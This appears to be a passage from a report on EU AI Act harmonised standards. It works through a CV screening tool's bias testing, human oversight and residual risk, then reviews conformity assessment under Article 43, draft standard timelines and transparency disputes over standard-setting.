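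This test requires data on the applicants' sex. Comparing ethnic groups would require special category data, which EU data protection law restricts. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as it stood in June 2025, allowed providers to process such data only where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Davenport reported that the committee was not standardising Article 10(5), partly because it didn't know how to standardise that phrase.

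**Data correction and accuracy retest.** Following the dataset and bias standards, the provider has recruiters relabel the CVs that show career breaks and adds more examples of qualified people who took a break. It retrains the model and repeats the test. Accuracy rises to 88.2%, but the ratio is only 0.87 and the gap between qualified women and men is 7 points, so the tool still fails two criteria.

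**Human oversight.** The provider adds a step in which a recruiter reads the CVs of applicants who score just below the cut-off. The recruiter does not see the scores, which reduces automation bias. In a trial, recruiters add 26 women and 14 men to the shortlist, and 21 of the women and 12 of the men are qualified.

| | Original tool | After data correction | With recruiter review |
|---|---|---|---|
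| Women shortlisted | 18.0% | 25.2% | 27.8% |
| Men shortlisted | 30.0% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Qualified women shortlisted | 50% | 72% | 79% |
| Qualified men shortlisted | 80% | 79% | 83% |
| Overall accuracy | 85.0% | 88.2% | 89.5% |

**Residual risk decision.** The measured results now meet all three criteria, but the provider has two further questions to settle.

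The first is the statistical uncertainty of the result. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.80 to 1.05, so the true ratio could be well below the limit. If the criterion applied to the lower end of the interval, the provider would need more than 70,000 applicants per group to pass at the same selection rates. A criterion of "at least 0.90" is incomplete until the provider specifies how much statistical confidence is required.

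The second is whether employers will carry out the review. If they skip it, the ratio falls back to 0.87. The human oversight draft has a clause on limits to residual risk when deployers implement the oversight, so the provider can't assume that an instruction in the manual is enough. The provider could instead design the tool to hold each borderline rejection until a recruiter has reviewed the CV.

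If the provider accepts the residual risk, it records the reasons in the risk management file and considers this risk together with the others, such as bias against older applicants or poisoned training data. After release, the provider uses the logs to check how often recruiters overturn the tool's decisions. If the ratio drops below 0.90 in use, it must evaluate the risk again.

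## Conformity assessment and the gaps that reviewers found

Even after accepting the residual risk, the provider of the CV screening tool has to complete a conformity assessment under Article 43 before putting the tool on the market. Working Group 2's standard for that assessment is still a draft.

### The draft and the earlier technical report

The conformity assessment draft is prEN 18285, *AI Conformity assessment framework*. The project started on 16 October 2024, according to DIN, and Portail Qualité listed it as under development in July 2026. According to DIN's record, the draft is intended for providers of high-risk systems, although other providers can use it voluntarily.

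StandICT.eu's *AI Conformity assessment framework (prEN 18285)* gives a different scope, probably from an earlier version, in which the main readers are the people who develop, own and run certification schemes, and providers are a secondary audience. A provider could follow a standard with DIN's scope step by step, while one with StandICT.eu's scope would mostly help someone design a certification scheme. DIN's version fits Article 43 better, because the Act makes the provider responsible for the assessment even when a notified body takes part. Scheme developers may get their own document anyway, since the international committee is working on ISO/IEC 42007, which offers guidance on developing such schemes.

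JTC 21 had already produced a technical report on conformity assessment, CEN/CLC/TR 17894, which Genorma's *CEN/CLC/TR 17894:2024* (2024) lists as published on 18 December 2024. The report reviews existing methods and analyses the gaps, across industries and within particular industries, according to BSI's *Artificial intelligence conformity assessment*. It covers products, services, processes, management systems and organisations. It describes how people assess AI, while the draft prEN 18285 specifies how to do so under the AI Act. Providers can't use the report to show compliance.

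The legal benefit of the finished standard is less clear. The European Commission's request covers Article 43, but, as with Article 17, its wording on the presumption of conformity doesn't extend to that article. Because Article 43 describes a procedure, a provider that follows prEN 18285 might be able to show that it carried out the assessment properly, but not that the system meets the essential requirements.

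### How quality management and assessment depend on each other

Annex B of the quality management draft links the quality management system to the conformity assessment standard, prEN 18285, although it gives the wrong number for that standard. The provider's quality records and technical documentation are evidence for the assessment, and the assessment checks that the quality management system contains everything Article 17 requires.

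This matches the Act's procedure for internal control, in Annex VI. The provider has to do three things:

- verify that its quality management system complies with Article 17
- examine the technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets the essential requirements
- verify that the design process and the post-market monitoring are consistent with that documentation

Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can also ask for more evidence or further tests.

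Article 17 adds another connection because, as Smith notes, the provider's compliance strategy has to include procedures for managing conformity assessment and changes to the system. If the provider of the CV tool retrains its model a year after release, it has to use its quality procedures to decide whether this is a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment. That assessment would cover the same procedures again.

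Providers of hiring tools use internal control, so the same company writes the records and assesses them. The draft standard prEN 18285 could be most useful in such cases, because a small provider may have no assessment methods of its own, whereas a notified body does.

### What an assessor can measure against

If a provider follows EN 18286, the assessor can presume that it meets the parts of Article 17 listed in Annex ZA, which makes the first of the three checks easier. But if the adopted text keeps the draft's condition that risk management must comply with Article 9, the assessor can't finish this check without also judging the risk method, and no cited standard covers that.

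The second check, on the AI system itself, depends on how the provider chose its measures under clause 4.4.3 of the quality management draft.

| Basis of the provider's measure | What the assessor compares it with | What the assessor still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cited harmonised standard | The clauses of the standard, as far as Annex ZA covers the requirement | Whether the provider followed them, and any limits the standard leaves to the provider |
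| Unfinished draft | The article of the Act | Whether the draft's method satisfies the article, and whether the provider followed it |
| Provider's own method | The article of the Act | Whether the method is sound and the evidence sufficient |

A draft standard gives the provider no legal advantage, but it may be more persuasive than the provider's own method because experts from many countries have worked on it. The provider has to record which version it used and, if the final text differs, compare the two.

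In the CV example, an assessor can confirm that the tool met the provider's minimum ratio of 0.90. The assessor will find it much harder to judge whether 0.90 was the right minimum and whether it should have applied to the lower end of the confidence interval. Article 9 does not specify either, so two competent assessors could reach opposite conclusions from the same file.

Under the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards, requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests should be reproducible and objectively verifiable. Working Group 2 can meet these criteria for the steps of a procedure, such as setting limits before testing, but a standard for every sector seems unlikely to meet them for the values of those limits.

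Certification bodies can already audit AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001, but the Commission rejected that standard as a basis for Article 17. An assessor can use the records behind an existing certificate, but still has to check them against Article 17.

For biometric systems, missing standards can also change who carries out the assessment. Article 43(1) lets the provider choose internal control, which means assessing its own system, only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications for the essential requirements. If these don't exist, or the provider has applied them only in part, a notified body must assess the system. Applying EN 18286 doesn't meet this condition, because it covers Article 17, which is not one of the essential requirements. A company that makes a high-risk face recognition system therefore can't use internal control until the Commission has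 cited standards for those requirements or adopted common specifications.

In February 2026 the Commission was considering guidance to fill the gaps left by the delayed standards. Guidance could make assessors' judgements more consistent, but following it would not give a system a presumption of conformity under the Act. The Commission was not planning common specifications, although it would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

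### The standards available before the deadlines

The Commission announced the citation of EN 18286 on 19 October 2026, five days after it published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The Commission can restrict a citation so that part of the standard gives no presumption of conformity. Providers and assessors therefore need to read the decision together with Annex ZA of the adopted text.

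It is the only standard to have reached this stage. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, reports that all the others were still under development. The table gives the latest recorded step for each.

| Document | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| prEN 18228, risk management | Submitted for enquiry, May 2026 |
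| prEN 18229-1, logging | Draft open for comment, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2, transparency | Under development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3, human oversight | Under development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4, accuracy | Project opened, August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-5, robustness | Project opened, August 2026 |
| prEN 18281, computer vision | Under development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | Under development, July 2026 |
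| prEN 18283, bias | Under development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18284, datasets | Under development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18285, conformity assessment | Under development, July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24970, logging | Under development, July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 23282, language systems | Under development, July 2026 |

European Parliament Research gives the deadline in the Commission's request as August 2025 rather than August 2026, but it has passed either way.

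The dates in the amended AI Act matter more to providers. The rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include hiring tools, apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I apply from 2 August 2028.

EN 18286 took about a year to go from its enquiry draft of October 2025 to citation in the Official Journal. At that pace, the Commission would cite the risk management standard around May 2027, roughly seven months before the first of these dates. A draft that enters enquiry after the beginning of December 2026 would miss that date, and the drafts on accuracy and robustness seem the most likely to do so.

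CEN and CENELEC can publish standards sooner by skipping the formal vote if the enquiry result is positive, under a decision described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). This could make the links between the standards worse, because JTC 21 would leave the enquiry comments to the next version, which it would start immediately after publication.

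Skipping the vote is reasonable when comments would only improve the wording, but it is riskier when they concern references. If a national body pointed out the outdated title in the risk management draft's reference to prEN 18229-1 and the committee then skipped the vote, the error could remain in the published standard until the next version. Providers would have to work out which document contained the missing requirements.

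The working groups see each draft for final comments before the enquiry, so that is the best time to check its references. But the check only works if the referenced documents are stable by then, and the trustworthiness framework was not stable in May 2026.

### What reviewers said about the links

Few published reviews deal directly with how the standards fit together. The clearest finding comes from the European Commission. In February 2025, about a dozen officials from its digital department and its Joint Research Centre reviewed all the draft harmonised standards. The Commission later named three main problems: the level of detail of the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and "the interplay between harmonised standards".

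The Commission's published account doesn't specify which links were faulty. The reviewed drafts also predate the October 2025 quality management draft and the May 2026 risk management draft, so some of the problems may have disappeared. The outdated references and the circle between risk management and logging suggest that others remain or that new ones have appeared.

Commission officials take part in the committee's technical coherence forum, which can compare drafts while the groups are still writing them. Later checks are less suited to comparing standards, because the checklist criteria the Commission describes mostly concern whether a single standard is clear, verifiable and consistent with the law. Two standards could each pass and still use a term differently, or each leave the same requirement for the other to cover.

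One of the criteria also fits Working Group 2's documents badly. Under that criterion, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. But a quality management standard consists largely of requirements for a company, including the competence of its staff. The Commission still cited EN 18286, so it evidently didn't treat the criterion as an obstacle.

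After publication, the European Parliament and member states can formally object if a standard doesn't fully meet the requirements it is meant to cover. The Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. This procedure works well when a standard's Annex ZA overstates what the standard covers. It would be harder to use against a gap between two standards if neither is presented as covering the missing part.

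In July 2026 the consumer organisation ANEC welcomed EN 18286, to which its experts had contributed from the beginning. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) presents the standard as a stronger safeguard against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI, and says it also addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. Annex ZA in the October 2025 draft listed none of the articles that set the Act's requirements on those subjects, so the description is easy to misread as saying that the standard covers those requirements.

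Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, criticised the standard-setting process in a complaint to the European Ombudsman. It argued that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting and that the public should know which interests the experts represent. The Commission replied that standards need technical expertise from industry. It also cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts.

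The results of that questionnaire are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders can't easily check how many experts answered. The complaint doesn't show that any particular link is wrong. Working Group 2 has a convenor from Small Business Standards, which represents small companies.

### What outsiders can check

Comments from the 2025 and 2026 enquiries could reveal more about the links, since national experts had the full drafts. But under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should not leave the bodies that take part in their work. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes ongoing projects as confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details.

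Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2's meetings. The Commission answered in August 2025 that its digital department didn't receive them directly. The minutes might have shown, for example, why the quality management draft has no normative references while the risk management draft has one.

In a letter to the Commission dated 30 April 2026, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho called the lack of transparency an important unresolved issue (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). She pointed out that the EU's Court of Justice had ruled on access to finished standards but not on access to documents about how committees write them.

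The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November found no maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she accepts that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards before approving them. She also encourages the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures and suggests how to do so. The decision gives some reassurance about the Commission's checks, but it doesn't give outsiders the documents they would need to repeat them.

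Standards become easier to access once the Commission has cited them. The Commission accepts that cited standards are part of EU law and that it therefore has to disclose them. This should now apply to EN 18286, so a researcher could ask for the adopted text and check whether CEN and CENELEC corrected the references in the October 2025 draft.

Following those references would be harder, because most of them lead to drafts that the Commission doesn't consider part of EU law. If the Commission cites the logging standard in the Official Journal while that standard still has a normative reference to ISO/IEC 24970, parts of ISO/IEC 24970 will be necessary for the presumption of conformity. The Commission's position covers standards cited in the Official Journal, but it doesn't settle whether the public could also demand access to a document that becomes binding only through another standard.
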